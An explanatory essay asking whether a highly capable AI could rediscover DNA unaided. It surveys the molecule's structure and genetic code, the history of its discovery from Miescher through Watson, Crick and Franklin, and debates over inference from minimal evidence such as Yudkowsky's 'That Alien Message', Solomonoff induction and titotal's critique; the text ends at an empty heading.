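# Could an advanced AI discover DNA without being told of it?

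## What DNA is, and three questions about finding it unaided

Deoxyribonucleic acid, or DNA, is the molecule in which living things store hereditary information. Biologists worked out its role and structure around the middle of the twentieth century. Whether a very capable AI could have done the same without being told that DNA exists is a question about rediscovery, which means reaching a known result without having had access to it. DNA makes a good test case because biologists know the right answer in great detail, down to the distances between atoms, so they can check how much of it a system has found. The case also bears on how much of any discovery comes from prior knowledge. Prior knowledge here means the facts, methods and assumptions a discoverer has before the new evidence arrives, along with the terms in which it can state a hypothesis.

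### The molecule and the code

Every living thing is made of one or more cells, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common types. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. A gene, in the simplest definition, is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making a protein. NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, estimates that humans have about 20,000 genes in a sequence of about 3 billion units. That sequence lies on 23 pairs of chromosomes, the tightly packed DNA molecules in the cell's nucleus.

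The units are nucleotides. Each has a phosphate group, a sugar and one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). The phosphates and sugars alternate to form a backbone that is the same throughout. The bases are attached to the sugars and can come in any order, so a strand of DNA resembles a line of text in a four-letter alphabet.

In the cell, two such strands wind around each other in a double helix, with the bases on the inside and each base weakly bonded to a partner on the other strand. A pairs with T, and G pairs with C. Watson and Crick (1953) explained in *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* that this is partly because of size. A and G are large bases, while T and C are small. Two large bases would not fit between the backbones, but a large one and a small one do. The positions of the hydrogen bonds then rule out every large-small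 pair except A with T and G with C.

Pairing makes copying possible. If one strand has the bases ATTGC, the strand alongside must have TAACG. When a cell prepares to divide, the two strands separate, new nucleotides attach to each by the same rule, and one molecule becomes two with the same sequence.

Cells use RNA to make proteins from the instructions in DNA. RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA, with a slightly different sugar and the base uracil (U) in place of thymine. Enzymes copy a gene's sequence into a strand of messenger RNA, which then passes through a ribosome, the particle that assembles proteins. The National Library of Medicine's *Deciphering the Genetic Code, 1958-1966* recounts that the biologist Sydney Brenner and others concluded that a ribosome can make any protein, depending on which messenger RNA passes through it.

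The ribosome takes the bases three at a time. Single bases could distinguish only 4 amino acids and pairs only 4 × 4 = 16, fewer than the 20 needed. Triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so most amino acids have several triplets (GAA and GAG both specify glutamic acid, for instance), and a few triplets mark the end of the chain.

### Five claims inside one discovery

"Knowing of DNA" covers at least five claims:

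1. Heredity works through discrete factors.
2. The factors form a linear text.
3. The text is in nucleic acid, the family of molecules to which DNA and RNA belong.
4. The molecule is a double helix with paired bases.
5. Each triplet of bases has a particular meaning.

Researchers established these by quite different methods, sometimes decades apart, and an AI system could likewise reach some of them and miss the rest.

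Inferring that heredity works through discrete factors requires no chemistry. Gregor Mendel, a monk who published his work on pea plants in 1866, wrote that the "striking regularity" with which the same hybrid forms kept reappearing prompted his experiments (*Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*, translated by Abbott and Fairbanks, 2016). He tallied traits in some 29,000 plants, according to Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map*, and inferred the factors from the counts. If every plant carries two copies of a factor for pod colour and passes on one at random, two plants that each have one green copy and one yellow will produce green-green, green-yellow, yellow-green and yellow-yellow offspring in equal numbers. If a single green copy is enough to make the pods green, green plants will outnumber yellow ones three to one, which is the kind of ratio Mendel saw.

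Geneticists also inferred the linear arrangement of genes by counting the offspring of crosses. Chromosomes in a pair can swap pieces when egg and sperm cells form, and a swap is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart than two that lie close together. Alfred Sturtevant, a student in T. H. Morgan's fruit fly laboratory at Columbia University, realized that he could treat the frequency of separation as a distance. If the distance from gene A to gene C equals the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, then B must lie between the other two. He published the resulting map in 1913, and his argument didn't depend on what chromosomes are made of. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* calls genetics in this period "purely instrumental" because geneticists used the gene to predict the results of crosses, whatever they believed about its physical basis.

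Sturtevant's map gives the order of the genes but leaves open whether each gene is itself a string of smaller symbols, so it doesn't quite show that the genes form a text. A system with only breeding records might well stop here, having worked out one and a half of the five claims.

Identifying the genetic material requires doing chemistry on cells. Most scientists long favoured proteins, mistakenly, because DNA looked too simple, as NHGRI notes. By May 1953 Watson and Crick could write that many lines of evidence indicated that DNA carries at least part of heredity. They added that, until their own model, no evidence had shown how DNA could duplicate itself exactly, as genetic material must. So biologists had good grounds for thinking that DNA was the genetic material before anyone had discovered the double helix.

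A researcher can also identify the right molecule but get its structure wrong. Watson and Crick (1953) began *A structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*, their first paper on the double helix, by rejecting a model from the chemists Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. That model had three intertwined chains, with the phosphates near the axis and the bases on the outside. Watson and Crick objected that the negatively charged phosphates would repel one another and that some of the atoms were too close together. The mistake also mattered for biology, because bases that face outward have no partners and so give no hint of how the molecule copies itself.

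The claim about triplets also has two parts, the size of the groups and the meaning of each one. Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, found the size without reading any bases. They studied mutants of a virus that infects bacteria, with changes in a gene the virus needs to grow on one particular strain. They theorized that these mutants had gained or lost a base. If the cell reads the sequence in groups of three from a fixed starting point, one extra base disrupts every group after it. For example, ABC ABC ABC with an extra B after the first group becomes ABC BAB CAB C. Removing a base a little further on restores the original grouping from that point.

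Crick and his colleagues sorted their mutants into plus and minus types, one type for additions and the other for deletions, without needing to know which was which. They then combined them:

- Two mutations of the same type in one gene should leave the reading out of step, and all 14 such pairs that they tried failed to grow on the test strain.
- For 28 combinations of a plus with a minus, the theory predicted that 19 would work and that 9 would fail, because in those 9 the misread stretch would contain an unacceptable triplet. All 28 came out as predicted.
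- Three mutations of the same type, in all six cases tested, gave a virus that grew again.

The last result is the most informative because three shifts of one place bring the reading back into step if the group size is three. The crosses showed only that the size was three or a multiple of three, but the team thought three more likely because of some further evidence about the mutagens.

Learning what any triplet meant took a different experiment. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA containing only uracil to a cell extract and got a protein chain containing only the amino acid phenylalanine. Crick and colleagues thought that the rest of the code "may well be solved within a year", but it took about six. Chemistry World's *Understanding how chemistry links RNA triplets to the properties of amino acids* dates the first match, UUU, to 1961; Nirenberg's group had 54 of the 64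 triplets by the middle of 1965, and the last one, UGA, was identified in 1967. The code also varies a little between living things (vertebrate mitochondria, the small structures that supply cells with energy, use a slightly different version), so a discoverer would probably have to test the triplets one by one.

### Explaining, deducing and inventing

To ask whether an AI could find DNA unaided is to ask three questions at once, and the answers may differ.

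**Could it explain living things from evidence?** Here the system has observations, such as breeding records, chemical analyses or X-ray patterns, and looks for an explanation. Philosophers call this abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for a surprising observation rather than deducing consequences or generalising from cases. The double helix is an example. Chemists had measured the bases in DNA from many sources and found that the amount of A always came close to the amount of T, and the amount of G to the amount of C, while the ratio of A to G varied. In Watson and Crick's structure, A can only sit opposite T and G opposite C, which explains the equal amounts. They acknowledged that the X-ray data published up to then could not test the model rigorously, and that the model rested in good part on chemical arguments about which shapes are possible, so they relied on prior knowledge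 as well as evidence.

**Could it deduce what heredity requires?** In this version, the system reasons from very general premises, without anyone examining a cell. It might start from the facts that offspring resemble their parents and that small changes can themselves be inherited, then work out what features any hereditary material must have. Biologists did some of this before 1953. Watson and Crick described earlier discussions in which the hereditary material had to be a template that either copied itself directly or first made a negative, which was then used to make the positive again. The template idea is part of the answer, but it doesn't specify DNA's sugar, phosphate or bases, and Watson and Crick added that nobody had explained in terms of atoms how such a template would work. Deduction seems likely to deliver, at most, a specification for a genetic polymer, a chain molecule whose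 order of units stores information that can be copied and inherited.

**Could it invent such a thing when asked for inventions?** Suppose someone asks a system for a thousand new inventions of any kind, without mentioning life, and one of them is a chain molecule that stores a message in the order of its units and serves as the template for its own copy. The system has invented a genetic polymer, but it has not learned that every cell in a pea plant contains one. Foresight of this kind is hard for people too. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many inventions of the following hundred years, though it also notes that people have foreseen some inventions decades or centuries ahead.

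Success means something different in each case. An explanation has to fit the observations, and with enough of them it could in principle reach all five claims, including the codon table. A deduction has to follow from its premises, and it is hard to see which general premises about heredity would imply that UUU stands for phenylalanine. An invention only has to work, so a molecule quite unlike DNA would do just as well.

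### What "without being told" leaves in place

The phrase "without being told" is also vague. A test designer can withhold anything from a single word to all human writing, and can separately decide whether the system may run experiments. How much experiments would help the system depends on how much the designer withholds.

| Withheld | What the system still has | If it may run experiments | If it may not |
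|---|---|---|---|
| The word "DNA" | All five claims, under other names | It can confirm what it has read | It can still read the answer |
| The fact: what the hereditary molecule is, how it is built and what its triplets mean | Chemistry, cell biology, breeding results, protein sequences | Almost any modern method, though a DNA sequencing machine would give the game away | It must infer the answer from published results in neighbouring fields |
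| All molecular biology | Chemistry, physics, mathematics, breeding records, chromosomes seen through a microscope | Crosses, analysis of cell extracts, X-ray work, once it has decided what to look for | It has older data that somebody collected for other purposes |
| All chemistry as well | Mathematics, the rest of physics, natural history, breeding records | Crosses at once, which could yield factors and their order; for the molecule it must first develop a chemistry | Factors and perhaps their order, if the records are good enough |
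| All human writing | Its own design and computing power, plus any raw data its builders supply | Whatever its sensors and instruments allow | Without raw data, nothing about living things |

The grade at which only the fact is missing is hard to set up cleanly, because traces of that fact appear throughout neighbouring fields. This problem, in which later knowledge slips into material meant to exclude it, is called leakage. For example, every abnormal human haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) studied in detail by 1961 differed from the normal kind by a single amino acid. Crick and colleagues used this as evidence that neighbouring triplets in the genetic code don't share bases, since if they did, a change to one base would usually alter three amino acids in a row. Even a careful editor might leave the haemoglobin finding in, because it looks like a fact about proteins.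 The test's designer has to decide whether such a fact is a clue the system may fairly use or part of the answer.

Selecting training text by date avoids some of these decisions. A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date, so its training text contains no later results, provided that the dates are right. A cutoff does not match any row of the table exactly. For example, text from before 1940 lacks decades of physics and computing as well as most of molecular biology.

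The wording of the request can also give away part of the answer. A system asked "Which molecule carries heredity?" can infer that a molecule does. It would have to discover that for itself if asked "Why do children resemble their parents?" Mendel and Sturtevant made much progress on questions of that sort without ever naming a substance.

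## What the human discoverers of DNA already knew

Discovering DNA took from 1869 to 1953. The people who did it relied at every step on facts and methods that others had developed for other purposes, and on a few assumptions that turned out to be false.

### From nuclein to the gene

In 1869 the Swiss physician Friedrich Miescher was studying the chemistry of white blood cells, which he washed out of used surgical bandages. He extracted a substance from their nuclei and named it nuclein. It was rich in phosphorus, and a protein-digesting enzyme could not break it down. To recognize it as new, he had to know that cells have nuclei and how proteins behave. He wasn't looking for Mendel's hereditary factors, since almost nobody had noticed Mendel's paper, published three years earlier.

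Later chemists identified the parts of nucleic acid, and in 1910 the biochemist Phoebus Levene proposed that the four bases occur in equal numbers, in a block of four that repeats along the molecule. Most scientists still believed this in 1947, according to Dolgin's *Hints of a Helix, circa 1947*. Equal numbers don't imply any particular order, so the repetition was an extra assumption. It also severely limited how much information the molecule could carry. Four different bases can be arranged in only 24 orders, so a chain that repeats one such block can carry at most 24 different messages, however long it is. A chain of just 20 bases in any order has about a trillion possible sequences.

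Proteins seemed much better suited than DNA to be the genetic material. The biologist Max Delbrück called DNA "so stupid a substance", according to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*. In 1936 Wendell Stanley mistakenly reported that the active part of the tobacco mosaic virus was a protein, which strengthened the case for protein because most biologists thought that viruses resembled genes. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, notes that Stanley won a Nobel Prize for the claim ten years later.

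The evidence against this view came from medicine. Frederick Griffith, a British bacteriologist, worked on pneumococci, bacteria that cause pneumonia. They come in several inherited types, and a type can have a smooth, deadly form with a protective coat and a rough form that rarely causes disease. In an experiment he published in 1928, Griffith injected mice with live rough bacteria of type I and heat-killed smooth bacteria of type II. Neither did any harm alone, but the mixture killed the mice, and Griffith recovered live smooth bacteria of type II from the bodies. The descendants of these bacteria were smooth too. The change of type matters because type I bacteria that had merely regrown their coats would still have been type I. Griffith could see the change only because researchers had already sorted pneumococci into types to find out why serum from one patient often failed to help another.

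Oswald Avery's group at the Rockefeller Institute in New York tried to identify what had passed from the dead cells to the living ones. His trainee J. L. Alloway showed that an extract of killed smooth cells could transform rough ones without using a mouse. Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty then purified the extract, obtaining 10 to 25 milligrams of active material from 75 litres of bacterial culture. The extract contained polysaccharides (chains of sugars), proteins, RNA and DNA, so they removed components selectively. It still transformed bacteria after they added enzymes that inactivate proteins or polysaccharides, but not after they added an enzyme that destroys DNA. Chemical analysis and several physical tests supported this result, which they published in 1944.

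The argument works only if the experimenter already knows which molecule each enzyme attacks. The 1944 paper also acknowledges that a trace of protein might have survived and caused the transformation. Alfred Mirsky, a colleague at Rockefeller, argued this objection forcefully. Other biologists were doubtful because they did not think bacteria had genes at all. Cobb's account of slow acceptance seems more accurate than the one in Works in Progress, which treats the question as settled in 1944. Cobb cites a *Nature* article from as late as 1961 that still allowed for genes made of protein.

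Avery's result did lead other researchers to re-examine DNA. Erwin Chargaff measured its bases with new techniques and found the ratios described earlier, which vary between sources in a way that contradicted Levene's hypothesis. In 1950 the biologist Daniel Mazia set out two conditions that any genetic material would have to meet. Every ordinary cell of a species should contain the same amount of it, and the amount should double when a cell divides and halve when egg and sperm cells form. Even the crude measurements of the time showed that no protein met both, and Mazia reluctantly accepted that DNA had a genetic role.

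Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published the best-known experiment in 1952. They used a virus that infects bacteria and consists almost entirely of protein and DNA. The protein contains sulphur, which DNA lacks, and the DNA contains nearly all of the virus's phosphorus. Hershey and Chase grew some viruses with radioactive sulphur and others with radioactive phosphorus to follow the protein and the DNA separately. They let the viruses attach to bacteria, used a kitchen blender to shear off whatever remained outside, and spun the mixture so that the bacteria sank. Most of the sulphur stayed in the liquid, while most of the phosphorus sank with the bacteria. The next generation of viruses also contained a good part of the parent viruses' phosphorus but hardly any of the sulphur.

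Cobb argues that the samples in the Hershey–Chase experiment were too contaminated to prove that genes are made of DNA, and that Hershey never claimed they did, though textbooks often present the experiment as proof. In 1953 Hershey was still arguing that DNA was probably not the only carrier of heredity. Cobb thinks that data of this quality would have convinced nobody without Avery's work, so the experiment's influence depended heavily on what its readers already believed.

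### Inferring the double helix

Chemists can study a molecule's structure by passing X-rays through a sample and photographing how they scatter. The photograph records the strength of each scattered wave but not the relative positions of the waves' peaks, which are needed to calculate the structure directly. With a fibre like DNA, the practical method was to propose a structure, work out the pattern it would produce and compare that with the photograph. Researchers therefore needed a good candidate structure before the data could be of much use.

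The quality of the photographs also depended on skill in preparing the fibres. *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* (Klug, 2004) reconstructs this work at King's College London, partly from Rosalind Franklin's notebooks. Maurice Wilkins obtained long, unbroken DNA molecules from a laboratory in Berne and found a way to draw them into uniform fibres. Franklin, who joined in 1951, controlled the humidity around the fibres and discovered that DNA has two forms, a drier one she called A and a wetter, longer one she called B. Earlier workers had mostly photographed a mixture of the two without realizing it.

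Four measurements from King's did most of the work in fixing the outline of the molecule:

- In photographs of the B form, the spots make an X, as they would for a helix. The spacing between rows of spots corresponds to one full turn every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).
- A strong spot further out corresponds to a distance of 3.4 ångströms, which is the gap between one base and the next in the stack. Since 34 ÷ 3.4 = 10, each turn contains ten units.
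- The molecules pack together like cylinders about 20 ångströms across.
- The density of the fibres shows how much material each repeat of the structure contains. Franklin's figures for the A form allowed between 16 and 24 nucleotides. Two chains with ten each would need 20.

The measurements came from DNA, but interpreting the X-shaped diffraction pattern required a mathematical theory of how helices scatter X-rays. Alex Stokes at King's worked one out in 1951, and Crick did the same independently with two colleagues. The density measurement was also rather imprecise, and from it Franklin at first concluded only that DNA had two or three chains.

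The symmetry of the A form settled whether DNA had two chains or three. Franklin had found that its crystals belong to a class called C2, which means that a half turn about an axis at right angles to the fibre leaves the structure looking the same. A DNA chain has a direction, because each phosphate links two sugars and attaches to a carbon atom at a different position in each. The half turn flips the molecule upside down, so a chain that ran up now runs down. The molecule can look unchanged only if as many chains run up as down. Three chains can't be split equally, so there had to be two, running in opposite directions.

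Franklin missed this implication of her own result, and she later told Klug that she could have kicked herself. Her training was in coals and chars, which are much less ordered than true crystals. Crick understood the implication in February 1953, when he read the same result in a report on the King's work that his supervisor, Max Perutz, had received as a member of a research committee. He saw it because the haemoglobin crystals he was studying for his doctorate happened to have the same symmetry.

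The symmetry also led Crick to correct a model that Watson was building. The model's two chains ran in the same direction, with 20 nucleotides per turn and therefore 18 degrees of rotation between neighbours, which crowded the sugars together. Crick realized that each chain had ten nucleotides per turn, which made the rotation 36 degrees. Watson found the new version easier to build.

They still had to fit the bases into the middle, and here the X-ray data gave little help. Watson and Crick borrowed most of what they needed:

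- Daniel Brown and Alexander Todd had worked out how the sugars, phosphates and bases join together only about two years earlier.
- Sven Furberg, a Norwegian scientist, had proposed a helix with its bases on the inside and had described how the sugar sits relative to the base. Franklin had also argued, from the way DNA takes up water, that the phosphates were on the outside.
- John Masson Gulland's group had shown in 1947 that hydrogen bonds link the bases, as Dolgin reports. They added strong acids and alkalis to intact DNA and measured how it responded.

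Watson first tried to pair each base with another of its own kind. In the last week of February, Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared the office, told him he was using the wrong chemical forms of the bases. A base can in principle exist in several forms that differ in where some of its hydrogen atoms sit. A hydrogen bond needs a hydrogen atom on one side and a suitable atom without one on the other, so the form determines which bases can bond. Watson cut the corrected shapes out of cardboard and moved them around on a table. He found that A paired with T had almost exactly the same outline as G paired with C, so the backbones could stay the same distance apart whatever the sequence.

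Each pair also fitted either way round, as the C2 symmetry required. Watson had not explicitly used the symmetry when he looked for pairs, so this agreement was a real test of the idea. The pairing also explained Chargaff's ratios. The number and direction of the chains came from data about DNA, interpreted with some crystallography. The pairing, which explains how DNA is copied, came mainly from general chemistry and was checked against Chargaff's data.

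Someone who distrusted borrowed assumptions would have waited much longer for an answer. Franklin preferred to work from the data, and she concentrated on the A form because its sharper photographs held more information. Her method of analysis gives the distances between atoms without first requiring a model, but researchers had never applied it to so large a repeating unit. An oddly aligned fibre made her doubt for months that the A form was helical. By January 1953 she had established that it had two chains running in opposite directions, but then the analysis stalled. After the model appeared, Wilkins's group spent about seven years testing it against better photographs. Klug says the formal proof of the helix and its base pairing arguably came only in 1979, when Drew and Dickerson solved a short piece of DNA by a method that did not depend on a proposed structure.

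### Why Pauling got it wrong

Linus Pauling was perhaps the best chemist of his time. In 1951 he had correctly predicted two of the main ways protein chains fold, using the model-building method that Watson and Crick later copied from him. When he and Robert Corey turned to DNA in late 1952, they had as much skill as anyone and much the same knowledge of chemistry as Watson and Crick, but far worse X-ray data. According to Arizona State University's article on *A Proposed Structure for the Nucleic Acids* (1953), their own photographs were poor, so they relied on those William Astbury had published in 1938. Pauling had asked to see the King's photographs in 1952, but King's refused.

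Pauling and Corey arrived at three chains by a short calculation. They estimated from how the molecules packed together that each had a cross-section of 303 square ångströms. From the density of DNA and the weight of a nucleotide, they calculated that each nucleotide took up 338 cubic ångströms, and therefore 338 ÷ 303 = 1.12 ångströms of the molecule's length. The photographs showed a repeat every 3.4 ångströms, about three times as much, so Pauling and Corey concluded that three nucleotides lay at each level, one from each of three chains.

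The historian Robert Olby attributes the three chains in Pauling and Corey's model of DNA to incorrect calculations. They used the weight of a dry nucleotide, which left out any water in the fibre. If water had made up a third of the fibre's weight, each nucleotide with its water would have taken up 50% more volume, and the same calculation would have given two chains.

After settling on three chains, Pauling and Corey had to decide what went in the middle. They thought that the bases and sugars were the wrong shape to pack together there, which left the phosphates. To keep the phosphates from repelling one another, they assumed that each had kept a hydrogen atom, which would cancel its charge and allow hydrogen bonds between the chains. But DNA is an acid, and under normal conditions it loses those hydrogen atoms. Pauling was also not fully convinced that DNA was the genetic material. He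 thought about how it might work with proteins, and outward-facing bases suited that idea well enough.

Watson and Crick had made nearly the same mistake. In late 1951 Watson came back from a talk by Franklin with the wrong figure for DNA's water content, and he and Crick took a week to build a model with three chains and the phosphates on the inside. When Franklin saw the model, she asked where the water was. The same two people found the right structure in 1953, so talent can't explain the difference between the two attempts. By then they had a sharper photograph, the symmetry of the crystals and Donohue's advice.

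People disagree about how soon Pauling would have recovered from his mistake. Watson and Crick thought he was about six weeks from the answer, according to the notes in the Exploratorium's reprint of *A structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*. Klug doubts it, arguing that Pauling had great insight but could not manage without data. Franklin also wrote to Pauling to explain what was wrong with his model but, as the National Library of Medicine notes, failed to change his mind, which is further evidence against a quick recovery.

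A very capable AI that had only what was in print at the end of 1952 would have been in much the same position as Pauling. It could well have avoided his error about the phosphates, which Watson and Crick spotted as soon as they read his manuscript, and it might have thought to allow for water. It would have had more trouble establishing that DNA has two chains running in opposite directions, because the symmetry of the A form was in an unpublished report. Perhaps it could have listed the double helix as one of several candidates. Crick and Watson (1954), in *The Complementary Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid*, wrote that without the data from King's their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

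### Whether the discovery depended on particular people

Avery had an operation for a thyroid disease in 1934, ten years before his famous paper. Cobb asks what would have happened if he had died on the operating table, and sketches four other routes to the genetic role of DNA:

- **Someone else does the same kind of experiment.** Avery's brother Roy, a microbiologist, or his flatmate and colleague Alphonse Dochez might have taken up the work, with little delay. Otherwise a virus researcher might have done something like the Hershey–Chase experiment, though it would have needed cleaner results to persuade people who still believed in protein genes.
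- **The structure comes first.** Astbury could have gone on to find the double helix because he was interested in how chromosomes are built. Biologists might then have known about base pairing for years while assuming that the order of the bases was repetitive.
- **Researchers work backwards from proteins.** By the mid-1940s biologists knew that RNA increases in cells that are making protein. Once they learned that RNA carries a message in the order of its bases, they would have asked whether DNA could do the same.
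- **Several lines of evidence converge.** Somebody could have followed Mazia's reasoning about the amount of material in each cell, proposed DNA as a heresy, and then looked for experimental proof.

Cobb expects that most of these routes would have been slower and more complicated than the real one, but that all of them would have succeeded eventually. The second is the most instructive for rediscovery. In it, people find the exact structure of DNA but don't realize that it holds hereditary information, because they already believe that genes are made of protein.

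Franklin finished a draft paper on the structure of DNA on 17 March 1953, the day before Watson and Crick's manuscript reached King's. Her draft describes two helical chains with the phosphates outside and the bases inside. She had not yet seen that the chains of the B form run in opposite directions. She had the idea that the two large bases were interchangeable with each other, as were the two small ones, but she had not worked out the specific pairs. Klug and Crick discussed this several times and agreed that she would have solved the structure. They thought it would have come out gradually, without the impact of a single short paper.

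The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had made a similar argument in 1972, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*. He thought that without Watson and Crick, various people would have published parts of the answer over a longer period, along with some wrong structures. On this view, the content would have been discovered anyway, but Watson and Crick shaped its presentation as much as a novelist shapes a novel. Crick gave the individuals less credit, remarking that the structure had made Watson and Crick rather than the other way round.

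The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery, in which several people independently reach the same result, is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to belong to one person only because the rivals stopped when they heard the news. The history of DNA fits this quite well. Three botanists independently rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900, two groups later worked out the theory of X-ray scattering by helices in the same year, and Franklin realized for herself that the order of the bases could encode endless variety. Scientists can also arrive at similar wrong answers, as Pauling and Corey, Watson and Crick (in 1951), and R. D. B. Fraser did when they each produced a three-chain model of DNA.

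These arguments cannot be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the 1940s without Avery. Cobb says he wrote his essay chiefly to provoke and entertain, and historians disagree about whether such speculation is useful at all. Multiple discovery is also weak evidence about what a mind could find unaided, because the people who converged on DNA had read the same journals and learned the same chemistry. This shared knowledge often made them replaceable, but it did not guarantee progress. Griffith and the German bacteriologist Fred Neufeld both worked on transformation, but neither tried in the 1930s to identify the transforming substance.

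## How much could be inferred from very little evidence

The people who discovered DNA had decades of data and still misread some of it. A much more capable reasoner could presumably discover it with less. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the extreme claim that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame.

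Yudkowsky thought that a Bayesian superintelligence with very little evidence would already be actively considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. Such a system would be far more capable than any human mind, and it would give each hypothesis a probability and adjust it by a fixed rule as evidence came in. Yudkowsky allowed that the theory was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's older one, in which masses attract one another. But he thought the system might even guess general relativity from a single video frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

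### The argument behind the claim

In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit per second. Over about seven weeks, people receive some 4.2 million bits, which form a kind of picture. These people have an average IQ of 140 on today's scale, and they have ten years to think before the next picture arrives. By then two theories remain. In one, the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a simple rule. The first 128 bits of the second picture are strong evidence against the automaton theory. The third picture shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists revise their equations.

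The aliens who send the pictures think so slowly that a decade on Earth feels like a moment to them. The humans therefore represent a fast AI, and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently.

The argument has four premises:

1. The laws of physics are short.
2. A good reasoner gives priority to short hypotheses, so it reaches the true laws early.
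3. A few frames of video contain enough information to favour the right hypotheses over the wrong ones.
4. The reasoner has all the computing power it needs.

Yudkowsky supports the first two by noting that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out his geometries before Einstein had a use for them. He also thinks mathematicians would have invented calculus without ever seeing a ball accelerate. Commenters under the story objected that its humans brought much more than mathematics to the first picture, because they had lived in a physical world and had a long history of science. An AI that had only ever seen webcam footage would lack such facts and would have, at most, prior knowledge of methods.

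### A preference for short programs

Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, turns the preference for short hypotheses into an exact procedure:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis. A program's prediction is whatever string of bits it outputs.
2. Give each program a starting weight of 1/2ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
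3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far.
4. To predict the next bit, add up the weights of the surviving programs that output a 1 and compare the total with that of the programs that output a 0.

The weighting is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million, and a 40-bit program with about one in a trillion. The shorter program stays about a million times more probable for as long as both match the observations.

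Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim point out that there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, and that a wrong program has only about one chance in 2ᵐ of matching m bits of data by luck. Some defenders guess that general relativity would fit into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, while a photograph contains millions. On those figures, practically no wrong program of that length would match a photograph by luck.

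But a law of physics can't output a photograph by itself. The program also has to describe the camera, the apple, the planet and their place in the universe, which could take far more bits than the law. Under the simplicity prior, those bits count the same as the ones that state the law. A program with cruder physics and a more direct way of producing the pixels could therefore be shorter overall.

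The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Einstein's equation takes one line in a language that already includes the mathematics of curved space, but much more if the program must first define that mathematics. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when the data are endless but could determine which theory the reasoner favours after three frames. So the choice of language gives even this idealised reasoner something like prior knowledge.

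Nobody could build a reasoner that performs Solomonoff induction, because no computer can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce the required output. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction only as an upper limit on what anyone could extract from data. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to that limit.

### What three frames leave open

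In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the apple claim, beginning with what the frames could reveal. If the apple rotates slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. A system could guess from this that it is looking at a solid, three-dimensional object. With a third frame it could begin to measure acceleration.

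Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least four frames, because a constant acceleration will fit any three positions. This is also a problem for a weaker version of the claim, in a summary that accompanies *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost of the story for discussion. According to the summary, one or two frames would be enough to infer principles on the level of Galileo's law of falling bodies.

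titotal's main objection is that many laws fit the frames equally well:

- The camera is in a spaceship that is accelerating.
- The ground exerts a constant force on every object.
- Some invisible property like electric charge, rather than mass, determines the attraction.
- Objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them.
- Masses do attract one another, but the force falls off with the cube of the distance, say, and not with the square.

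Finding out how gravity changes with distance requires measuring it at different distances. The Earth's pull weakens by only about 3 parts in 10 million over a metre of height, which is too small a change for a webcam to detect.

Newton's law does not even look like the best of these hypotheses. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which seems to count against an attraction between masses. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each one by about a thirtieth of the width of an atom during a half-second fall. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but the correct one is still far too small to see.) To keep the law, the system would have to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. Defenders reply that any good reasoner will imagine a world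 beyond the frame, and that a planet is a natural guess once it has thought of attraction. That seems fair, but adding the planet makes the hypothesis longer.

General relativity would be even harder to infer from a video of an apple, because its predictions there are almost identical to Newton's. Astronomers told the two theories apart by observing effects that such a video would not show. Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it grazes the Sun.

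More footage would help less than one might expect. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, several billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. A system could try to average out the wind over many videos, but two apples close together also change the airflow around them, perhaps in a way that pushes them together every time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he used a delicate balance, a very heavy ball and an enclosure that kept out the wind, and nobody would film such a setup by accident.

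titotal also played a trick on the reader. The critique opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. If an AI cannot rule out that its own pictures come from a simulation, it can't assume that whatever produced them must obey the laws of our universe. Defenders answer that somebody modelled the apple on a real one, so the system could ask what kind of universe contains people who make such pictures. This is a reasonable thing to ask, but the answer would depend on a long chain of guesses.

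### How much information is in the light

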